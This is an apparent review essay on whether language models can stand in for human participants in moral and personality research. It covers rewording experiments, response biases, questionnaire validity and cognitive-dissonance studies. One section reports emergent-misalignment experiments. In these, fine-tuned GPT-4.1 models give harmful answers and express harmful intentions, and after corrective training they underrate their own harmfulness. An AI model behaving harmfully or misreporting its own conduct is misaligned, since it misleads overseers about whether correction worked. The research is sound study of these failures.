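A language model can stand in for people only if its answers resemble theirs. Moral judgment is a convenient place to check this because psychologists have collected people's ratings of good and bad acts for decades. We should also expect language models to do well here, since people constantly write down what they think of each other's conduct, though they write much less about what they themselves do when nobody is looking.

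In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, give moral ratings to 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, which ranged from yelling at a server to harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. Many readers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants, at least in studies where people rate short written scenarios. Much of the research since then has been about what such a correlation shows.

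### Changing one word

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were too familiar. A network trained on text should respond well to sentences that resemble its training data, but a sentence can resemble that data and still mean something new. Psychologists mostly want answers to questions that people haven't already answered.

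One study reworded 30 of Dillion's scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words the same, sometimes altering only a single letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions on a scale from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions ten times. The people and the models were told that any strange wording was not a mistake.

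People gave an average rating of 2.60 to someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and -1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, gave 3.86 and 3.81. In another scenario, a runner takes a shortcut on a marathon course to win. In the reworded version, the runner just runs on the course to win. People's average rating rose from -2.51 to 1.22, while GPT-4o mini's went from -3.80 to -3.90.

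| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The correlations for the original scenarios show little beyond whether a model can tell good from bad. All 30 acts were plainly good or plainly bad, and people's average ratings were 2.4 or higher for every good act and -1.96 or lower for every bad one. A rater who gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would also have correlated with people's ratings at 0.99.

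The models also differed from each other. Llama and Centaur moved a little over half as far as people did, and GPT-4o mini less than a fifth as far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini both changed little, but they reacted to different scenarios. A psychologist who used only one of these models would get an answer that depended on which one they chose.

Some of the rewordings are absurd, which makes the human ratings harder to interpret. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People's average rating was -0.06, but the standard deviation was 2.47, so they disagreed widely. Some of the change in human ratings may have come from people being confused by the question. That confusion doesn't justify the models' answers about the marathon or the prisoners.

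Schröder and colleagues' explanation, that models follow the wording and ignore the meaning, also seems too simple. In a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, changing "shame" to "shave" moved people's ratings by 3.4 but GPT-4o mini's by less than 0.1. In another, where a person sets traps for stray cats, changing the cats to rats moved people's ratings by 4.0 and GPT-4o mini's by 2.4. GPT-4o mini's ratings therefore reflected some changes of meaning but not others. All four models derive from ones released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models' ratings may reflect more of these changes.

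Schröder and colleagues concluded that psychologists should not use language models as participants at all. That conclusion is stronger than the data require, but the data do support their more modest advice to check a model against human answers for every new use.

Models can make errors despite a high correlation with people's ratings, even without any rewording. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' moral ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human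 averages took 57 different values. Some of that gap arises because an average over many people can fall anywhere on a scale, while a single answer is usually a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

### Biases that people have, and one that they don't

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to four language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The other 13 included whether to report wrongdoing and whether to allow assisted dying.

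In the dilemmas about self-interest, the models were more altruistic than people. In the others, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did. They preferred doing nothing over acting more often, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

A second study, with 474 people, found a bias in the models that people did not share. Suppose someone is deciding whether to report a colleague. An adviser who answers no to "Should I report her?" ought to answer yes to "Should I keep quiet?" Most of the models tended to answer no to both, so their advice depended on how the question was worded. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the forum Reddit, found both biases again. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) independently found that models tend to answer no, whether no means agreeing or disagreeing.

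Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The one fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on psychological experiments. Chatbot training is therefore the likely source of the biases. A later study by an international team supports this. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports the team's finding that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the problem grows with each generation of models.

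This makes it hard to learn about people from the omission bias in models. The bias resembles the human one, and experiments on a chatbot are easy to run, but the chatbot acquires its bias when it is trained as a chatbot, so people's preference for inaction must have a different cause. Studying the pretrained model instead wouldn't help, because it doesn't have the bias.

Even the format of a question can change a model's moral answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers changed when they relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that the conclusions of earlier studies of models' moral judgments are unsound because the way those studies presented the options influenced the results.

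*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested whether newer models still have this problem. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and collected 1.35 million answers. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. These changes separate three biases a model might have that an ordinary yes-or-no question can't tell apart: favouring a particular word, favouring the option in a particular place, and affirming whatever the question proposes.

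Huang measured each tendency on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it scored -0.91 on the usual test, which compares a question with its opposite. Nearly all of this came from favouring the word "no" and the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for affirming or denying. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored only -0.08 on the usual test but 0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed, the largest such score in the study. The usual test would therefore have flagged Sonnet 4.5 but not Luna, although Luna's bias affected the verdict itself.

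All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one of these biases, and the newest models were not consistently better. Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible, but several when it didn't reason at all. However, when Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify them, the decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of the same acts on a graded scale, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models seem to have fairly stable judgments, which yes-or-no questions measure badly. Huang did not set out to test whether those judgments match people's.

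### The same verdict for different reasons

Most studies compare only the verdicts, but moral psychologists usually want to know the thinking behind them. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) examined this with a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. Depending on the version, the physician stays silent, reports the fraud within the hospital, reports it to an outside authority, or tells the press. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had already judged the physician's character and motives. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions, with each model answering as 200 different people for every version.

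The models mostly agreed with people about the physician's character. Their average ratings for the four versions of the story had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human sample. However, four averages are very few for a correlation, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it gave almost the same rating to a physician who stayed silent and one who went to the press, a contrast that is central to the story.

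The table shows how ratings on a six-point scale changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures are from the smaller sample.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
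| Wish to help | -0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -1.06 | -0.73 | -2.76 | -0.31 | -3.07 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | -0.20 | -0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | -0.38 |

People thought better of physicians who made a report and credited them with a stronger sense of duty, but not a stronger wish to help. They also suspected these physicians more strongly of wanting to harm a colleague. Every model, by contrast, rated reporting physicians as more motivated to help, and most rated them as little or no more hostile. When people suspected hostility, they thought less of the physician's character. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but that result is less certain than the others because the models gave so many top ratings that their ratings had little room to vary together.

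These models' verdicts on whistleblowers roughly match people's, but their ratings leave out much of the suspicion that whistleblowers often meet. The models are therefore little help in explaining that suspicion. Adjusting their ratings up or down to match the human averages would not fix this, because the ratings also differ from people's on which motives go with the act.

Models and people also respond differently when the circumstances of an act change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *Between Rules and Reality*, varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in a set of dilemmas in ways that can shift people's judgments. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule, but the changes that affected the models most were not the ones that affected people most. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that introducing an emotion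 systematically shifted the judgments of seven models, while people did not show the same shifts. Theories of moral judgment are largely about which circumstances matter and how much, so these differences are more serious for a psychologist than a constant error in the ratings.

### How often do models repeat published experiments?

One study of whistleblowing may be unrepresentative. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments, all based on written scenarios, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects, the effects of changing one thing, such as whether a harm was intended. They reproduced between 46 and 63 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another, for example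 if intention matters more when the harm is serious. The models did worse on sensitive subjects such as race, gender and ethics, so the overall figures probably overstate how well they can stand in for people in moral research.

The effects were also about two to three times as large as in people. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A psychologist who used the model as a pilot study for a human experiment would recruit only a ninth to a quarter of the people needed, and would probably miss the effect.

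Most worryingly, in experiments where people had shown no effect, the models showed a statistically significant one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. As the earlier example with Bayes' rule showed, a model's positive result is informative only if the model is more likely to show an effect when it is real than when it is not. Here the two rates are about the same. If 30 per cent of hypotheses were true, as in that example, a positive result from a model with Cui and colleagues' rates would barely change the probability that a hypothesis is true, leaving it between 0.27 and 0.34.

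That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because an experiment can miss a real effect in people if the effect is too small for the sample. Cui and colleagues point out that the models' answers contain less random variation than people's, which would make small effects easier to detect. Even so, a psychologist can't tell from the model alone which of its extra effects are real.

A more recent test suggests that some models get the size of an effect about right. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) uses an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some participants also saw an AI-generated label rating each headline's accuracy. For every human rating, the researchers gave a model details about the participant, such as their politics and age, and asked it to answer as that person. They then ran the same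 statistical analysis on both sets of answers.

People rated headlines that suited their own side as more accurate than headlines that suited the other side. This gap was 86 per cent as large in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as in people, 36 per cent as large in Gemma 2, a small Google model, and absent in an even smaller Llama model. AI labels had a tiny effect on people's ratings. GPT-5.2 matched that effect, while the Llama model greatly exaggerated it.

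This is good evidence that where one model fails, another may succeed. But it is one experiment, and it concerns the accuracy of news, not morality. The three models also differ in size, age and maker, so we can't tell which of these differences made GPT-5.2 better. Since Cui and colleagues found that models do worse on ethical subjects, we can't assume that success with headlines extends to moral dilemmas.

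### Centaur

If chatbot training makes models less like people, training on people's actual choices might have the opposite effect, which is the idea behind Centaur. Its makers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on decisions from psychological experiments, more than ten million of them according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us*. Psychological models have usually either explained how people think or predicted what they do, and the makers hope Centaur can help with both. Schröder and colleagues quote them as saying that it can simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language".

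The tests on moral scenarios do not support such a broad claim. In the rewording experiment, Centaur's answers correlated with people's at 0.61, about the same as the 0.64 for the Llama model it was built from. In Cheung and colleagues' study, Centaur had neither the exaggerated omission bias nor the yes-no bias, but nor did the pretrained Llama model. There is therefore no sign that training on ten million human decisions made Centaur better at reproducing moral judgments, though it may still predict other kinds of choice better than Llama does.

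Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to Centaur as a theory of the mind, however accurate it is. According to Schröder and colleagues, Bowers's group says that Centaur's makers did not give it difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and that nobody knows how to get a psychological theory out of it. More testing could answer the first objection. The last is more basic, because if we don't know how a network predicts people's choices, it is nearly as hard to understand as the people are.

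In a more general argument, Iris van Rooij and colleagues prove mathematically that no practical method can use observations of human behaviour to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. This counts against the claim that a model would match people in any experiment. It has less force against a modest claim, such as that a model predicts ratings of everyday wrongs, because the proof shows that mismatches must exist but not where they are.

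### Too little disagreement

A model's moral ratings usually vary less when it is asked repeatedly than people's ratings vary from one person to another. In Schröder and colleagues' study, people rated someone who executes surrendering enemy troops -2.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.37, so some of them must have found it acceptable. GPT-4o mini's rating was -4 all ten times.

That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had asked GPT-4o mini to answer as ten different people. Wu and Dreher did ask their models to, and it made little difference. An age gap of nearly 16 years between simulated people changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. In the versions where the physician reported the fraud to the hospital or an outside authority, every person Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated gave the same rating for sense of duty. Descriptions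 with more detail than age, gender and student status might work better. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing earlier research, also lists limited variance among the known faults of models' moral answers.

Low variation probably explains some of the inflated effects too. Psychologists usually express the size of an effect relative to how much individuals vary. If simulated people's answers vary half as much as real people's, the same difference between two averages will look twice as large. It will also be easier to detect, which may be one reason the models produced so many effects that people had not shown.

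Models also tend to reproduce some groups' views more closely than others'. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to a large international survey with those of people in many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of -0.70. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in the same year that models fine-tuned on human feedback gave opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. Asking a model to play someone from elsewhere does not reliably correct this. Schröder and colleagues cite a study by Kwok and colleagues in which models given such instructions still failed to reproduce cultural differences.

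Some researchers hope that simulated participants will be a cheap way to reach people other than the usual Western undergraduates. A model with this Western lean would give them more of the same kind of people. Most of the studies described here would not reveal this problem. The studies by Schröder and colleagues and by Cheung and colleagues both compared models with Americans, so a model could have matched the participants perfectly in either study and still been wrong about most of the world.

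### What is a matching average worth?

Defenders of simulated participants can accept most of this and still have a good case. Wu and Dreher, who criticize the use of simulated participants, acknowledge that models can forecast the average effects of many experiments, and that models given long interviews with particular people can approximate those people's answers. For some purposes, a researcher needs only an average. For example, someone who wants the most offensive of ten possible insults for an experiment could let a model choose it and then check the choice with a small group of people. Cui and colleagues similarly recommend using models for pilot tests and quick checks and keeping human participants for the study itself.

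Jacqueline Harding and colleagues reply that if we have to check a model's answers against people's, we might as well use the people's answers. They overlook that researchers could check a model on 50 scenarios and then use it for another thousand. But that works only if the thousand are like the 50, and the rewording experiment shows how hard that is to know. A researcher who had checked GPT-4o mini on the original marathon story would have had no reason to expect its answer to the reworded version.

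A matching average is much weaker evidence about a mind. It shows that the model's training contained enough information to predict the typical verdict, but not that the model reaches that verdict as people do, or even that any person holds it. People's ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners had an average of -1.35 and a standard deviation of 2.93, so many of them must have been far from the average. A model that answered -1.35 every time would match the average perfectly but misrepresent most of the participants.

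The problem is worse for studying character than for studying moral judgment in general. A person's character consists partly of traits that distinguish them from others, such as being more forgiving than most or slower to suspect a whistleblower's motives. Averaging over people removes those differences, so a model could predict every average correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to any one person's character.

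## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a model?

Psychologists write personality questionnaires to measure differences between people. Researchers often give these questionnaires to language models, and a model nearly always answers, so they can nearly always report a score. But a person's score is meaningful only because psychologists have checked it against other things they know about people, and those checks may not hold for a model.

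### What makes a score meaningful in people

Nobody can observe honesty directly, so psychologists infer it from people's answers to test questions. They trust the inference when the answers are consistent with one another, stay much the same from month to month, and predict what people do.

Answers hang together when they correlate in the expected groups. People who say they would refuse a bribe also tend to say they wouldn't flatter a boss for a raise, and neither answer reveals much about whether they enjoy parties. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among all the items. For HEXACO, the six-trait inventory, there should be six factors, and each item should depend mainly on one of them. A simple version of the theory behind a single item is

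answer = *a* + *b* × trait + noise.

Here *a* is the typical answer of someone with an average amount of the trait, and *b* is how much the answer changes as the trait increases.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance between two groups if people with the same amount of the trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. In the formula, *a* and *b* must be the same in both groups. Otherwise, equal scores can mean different things. Suppose that office staff and people who work from home take a three-item honesty test, scored from 1 to 5:

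| Item | Office staff | Home workers |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse a bribe | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Wouldn't flatter a boss for a raise | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Never takes supplies from the office | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The two groups have the same average score, but the home workers have no office, so items about stealing from the office don't measure their honesty. On the items that measure honesty in both groups, the home workers are less honest.

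Psychologists usually test for invariance in stages. They check that the same items group together in both populations, then that the items depend on the trait equally strongly, and then that the baseline *a* is the same. They can safely compare averages only if all three checks pass. Comparisons between human groups sometimes fail these checks too, especially when the groups come from different cultures. The earlier comparison between GPT-4's honesty-humility score and the human average is meaningful only if the questionnaire would pass every stage.

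### Do a model's answers hang together?

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* tests this with a 60-item version of HEXACO and a questionnaire on dark traits. The researchers gave both to 365 people in Britain and to three OpenAI models about 400 times each. The people's HEXACO answers formed seven groups instead of six, but most items grouped with others meant to measure the same trait.

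The models' answers failed at the earliest stage. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. In GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, one factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. For example, agreeing with "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings" lowers the extraversion score, and agreeing that one would steal a million dollars lowers the honesty score. These items have little in common except how they are scored. Neither model's answers about dark traits were suitable for factor analysis.

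The questionnaire items did not group sensibly in either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a psychologist who looked only at the total scores might have concluded that the questionnaires worked in GPT-4 and failed only in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In people, honesty-humility had correlations of -0.33 to -0.57 with the dark traits. The correlations were also negative in GPT-4, though weaker, at about -0.23. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they were about +0.41.

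However, the six HEXACO traits describe how people differ from each other, and these 400 answers all came from one model. If one woman filled in the questionnaire 400 times, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and we have no reason to expect that variation to form the same six groups. The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still be opposed in a single individual. It is not obvious that even this would hold from one sitting to the next. A fairer test would compare many different models, as psychologists compare many different people.

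Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, comes closer to this. The study gave 116 short scenarios to 21 models from six companies. It used moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed to explain moral disagreement in terms of a few basic concerns. In people, concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity should go together, as should concern for care and fairness. Models that took violations of loyalty seriously also tended to take violations of authority and sanctity seriously. But care was only weakly related to fairness and strongly related to authority and sanctity. The models therefore showed part of the expected structure, and even this is uncertain, because models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so 21 models provide less evidence than 21 unrelated people.

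In one of the loyalty scenarios, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Models rated violations of loyalty as less serious than Americans did, which might mean that they give loyalty less weight. Kirgis suggests that the ratings could instead reflect honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty and which companies deliberately train models to show. If so, a model's low loyalty score is partly a measure of its honesty, and the scenarios have the same fault as the item about office supplies. Kirgis also found that the ratings of larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, so a questionnaire that works for one generation of models may need checking again for the next.

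### Answers that look good

Some of the structure in models' answers may come from a tendency to give flattering ones. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models personality questions in batches of different sizes. In larger batches, the answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait, by 1.2 human standard deviations for GPT-4. The researchers think a larger batch makes it easier for a model to recognise a personality test. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain it.

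Those models are now old, but *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists socially desirable answers as a limitation of using models in psychology, along with instability over time and inconsistent answers to reverse-scored items. People also flatter themselves on questionnaires, particularly when applying for a job. But if a model's score depends on how many questions it gets at once, two studies can report different personalities for the same model.

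Flattering answers could also make a model's personality look more coherent than it is. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions' self-reports were steadier and scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores were also related more as they are in people, with self-control rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism. This pattern could reflect a real personality structure, but it would also appear if some runs produced more flattering answers than others, because all the desirable traits would then rise together.

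### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

Han and colleagues next tested whether the self-reports of 12 fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted what the models did. The models played a card game that measures risk-taking and did a word-association task that measures stereotyping. They also stated how confident they were in their answers to factual questions, and answered moral dilemmas again after a user disagreed with them. The team had used studies of people to predict the direction of many of the links between traits and tasks. For example, they expected more agreeable models to give in to the user more often. About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

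People's words are a poor guide to their conduct too. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these businesses, over 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Allan Wicker's 1969 review of the research found that attitudes rarely correlated with behaviour above 0.30. However, Daniel Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which a total of 5,002 people could cheat for money, and found that those with higher honesty-humility scores cheated less.

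Suppose that a trait and a task have a true correlation of 0.2 in people, and a researcher tests 27 people, the number of times Han and colleagues ran each model. By a rough calculation, the result would be statistically significant only about 17 per cent of the time, so the models' 24 per cent is not low. But about 99 per cent of the significant results would run in the right direction, compared with 52 per cent for the models. (This calculation ignores some complications in the researchers' analysis, such as testing six traits together.) The models' self-reports did badly because about half of these links ran in the wrong direction, which would rarely happen with people.

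Some of the largest models did better. Counting all the links, significant or not, 64 per cent ran in the same direction as in people for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o, and 82 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance, and with 12 models there is about a one-in-four probability that at least one would do that well by luck. But larger models may really be more consistent, and Han and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering.

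There are also reasons to doubt that the test was fair. The predictions came from differences between people, while the regressions compared each model with itself across repeated runs. A woman who rates herself slightly more agreeable on Tuesday than on Monday won't necessarily be more compliant on Tuesday. And the honesty task measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, but an honest person can be badly overconfident.

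The results from changing a model's persona are harder to explain away. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but showed little or no consistent change in how often they gave in to the user. Telling them to show self-control also changed their questionnaire answers but not the risks they took in the card game. Training a persona into a model may work differently from describing one in a prompt, since fine-tuning on narcissistic questionnaire answers did make models more willing to endorse harm.

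However, prompts can strongly affect choices in moral dilemmas. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a 2026 study in *Ethics & Behavior* by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues, who compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They measured four dark traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism) and three light ones (humanism, faith in humanity, and "Kantianism", or treating people as more than a means to an end). The analysis separated how much each choice was influenced by consequences, moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. In people, Machiavellianism and sadism were associated with less sensitivity to norms, and Kantianism with more.

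The models reproduced the direction of this pattern but exaggerated it. When the researchers told them to play dark characters, their sensitivity to norms dropped almost to zero, and all four dark traits produced much the same choices, even though the prompts explained the differences. Some overlap would be realistic, since dark traits tend to occur together in people. But a researcher who gave one of these models a high narcissism score would learn little more than that it was playing a bad person. This may also be why the prompts affected choices in the dilemmas more than behavior in Han and colleagues' tasks, since it is easier to tell what a villain should choose in a moral dilemma than how many cards a self-controlled person should turn over.

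### Models that rate themselves as harmful

The best evidence that a model's self-reports can track its behaviour comes from emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or the 6,000 insecure coding examples from the original experiment. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

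To measure harm, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and counted only the worst answer to each. They also asked the models what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and had them rate themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. In one indirect form of self-rating, each of two languages stood for a trait, and the model chose which one to use when answering an unrelated question. The models saw no examples of their own earlier behaviour. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

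| Training | Harm in answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models scored only 0.07 for harm and rated themselves as almost harmless. Across all 15 models, harm scores and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because they compared runs of the same model, while Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that differed enormously, and a test that misses small differences can still detect large ones.

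The self-ratings were less accurate after the corrective training. Models retrained on correct trivia answers scored 0.43 for harm, about the same as the insecure-code models at 0.39, but they rated themselves at only 0.14, while the insecure-code models rated themselves at 0.36. The problem was mostly in the two smaller models, which must have averaged about 0.56 for harm after the correct trivia answers, since the full-size GPT-4.1 fell to 0.18. A company that relied on the self-ratings would have thought the corrective training had worked much better than it had.

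The models also may not know anything about themselves. A model that gives malicious answers to many prompts might call itself evil, when asked, only because that is another malicious answer. Earlier work by Betley and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. They fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, and the models could later describe that tendency without any examples of it in the prompt, which general malice would not explain. A better test would train different models to have different vices and check whether each one rates itself worst on its own vice. If a model trained only to flatter users rated itself as insincere but not cruel, general malice would not explain its self-report.

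### GPT-4o's opinion of Putin

Psychologists have long reported that people who write an essay against their own opinion move towards the view they defended. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by changing the belief. The effect should be stronger when people feel they chose to write the essay, because someone who was following orders already has an excuse.

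Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. They had it write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay on an unrelated subject. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should give its true view, and asked it four questions about Putin. The main study had 900 trials. In half of them, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table shows its average opinion of Putin in standard deviations, where higher is more favourable.

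| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | -0.91 | -1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the view in the essay it had written, and moved further when it had been offered a choice of which essay to write. To check whether the chosen essays were simply more persuasive, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality of all 600 essays. Allowing for those quality ratings did not noticeably weaken the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but left open how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

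However, most of the shift does not fit dissonance theory. About three-quarters of the shift in the choice condition, measured from the ratings after an unrelated essay, also appeared when GPT-4o was following orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from a simpler process, in which favourable words about Putin in the essay make more favourable words likely afterwards. They base their argument for something like dissonance on the other quarter, because they see no reason why the simpler process should depend on choice.

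Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first and simpler of Lehr and colleagues' two studies, but in some conditions they supplied the essay themselves. The model's ratings still moved towards the essay's position. Dissonance is supposed to come from one's own act, so it can't explain a shift that also occurs when someone else has written the essay. They also object to treating the influence of earlier text as a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on the text before it, including the offer of a choice, and small changes in a prompt often have unexpected effects.

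In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reply that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Cummins and colleagues' experiment is a good reason not to call the basic shift dissonance. But it did not include the choice between essays, so it leaves the remaining quarter unexplained. The general point about sensitivity to prompts is plausible but doesn't explain why offering a choice should strengthen both positive and negative opinions. A better experiment would vary both who wrote the essay and whether there was a choice. It should also include a polite order and a blunt offer, because offering a choice usually also changes the tone of a request.

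David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the largest human version of the essay experiment, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Writing an essay against their own view changed people's attitudes more than writing a neutral one, but people who were offered a choice did not change significantly more than people who were not. GPT-4o did show the effect of choice that the theory predicts, so on this point its behavior may be closer to the textbook account than to how people behave.

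### What a matching verdict leaves out

Tests of moral judgment have a similar problem, because giving the same verdict as people is poor evidence of moral competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view. But reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so a model that departs from the majority is not necessarily less competent. Fewer than half of the papers asked for the reasons behind a verdict.

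Their most important objection is that whoever writes a scenario has already picked out the facts that matter, which is a large part of moral judgment. Only one of the 69 papers had models find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before judging.

Snoswell and colleagues ask whether models are fit to give moral advice, not whether they resemble people. Disagreement among people is less of a problem for a psychologist studying resemblance, since the standard is whatever people think, including how they disagree. But the objection about prepared scenarios is more serious for the study of character. If a questionnaire describes a hidden loss, an honest accountant and a dishonest one may both say that hiding it is wrong. They may still differ in whether they notice the loss in a hundred pages of accounts,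 and in what they do next.

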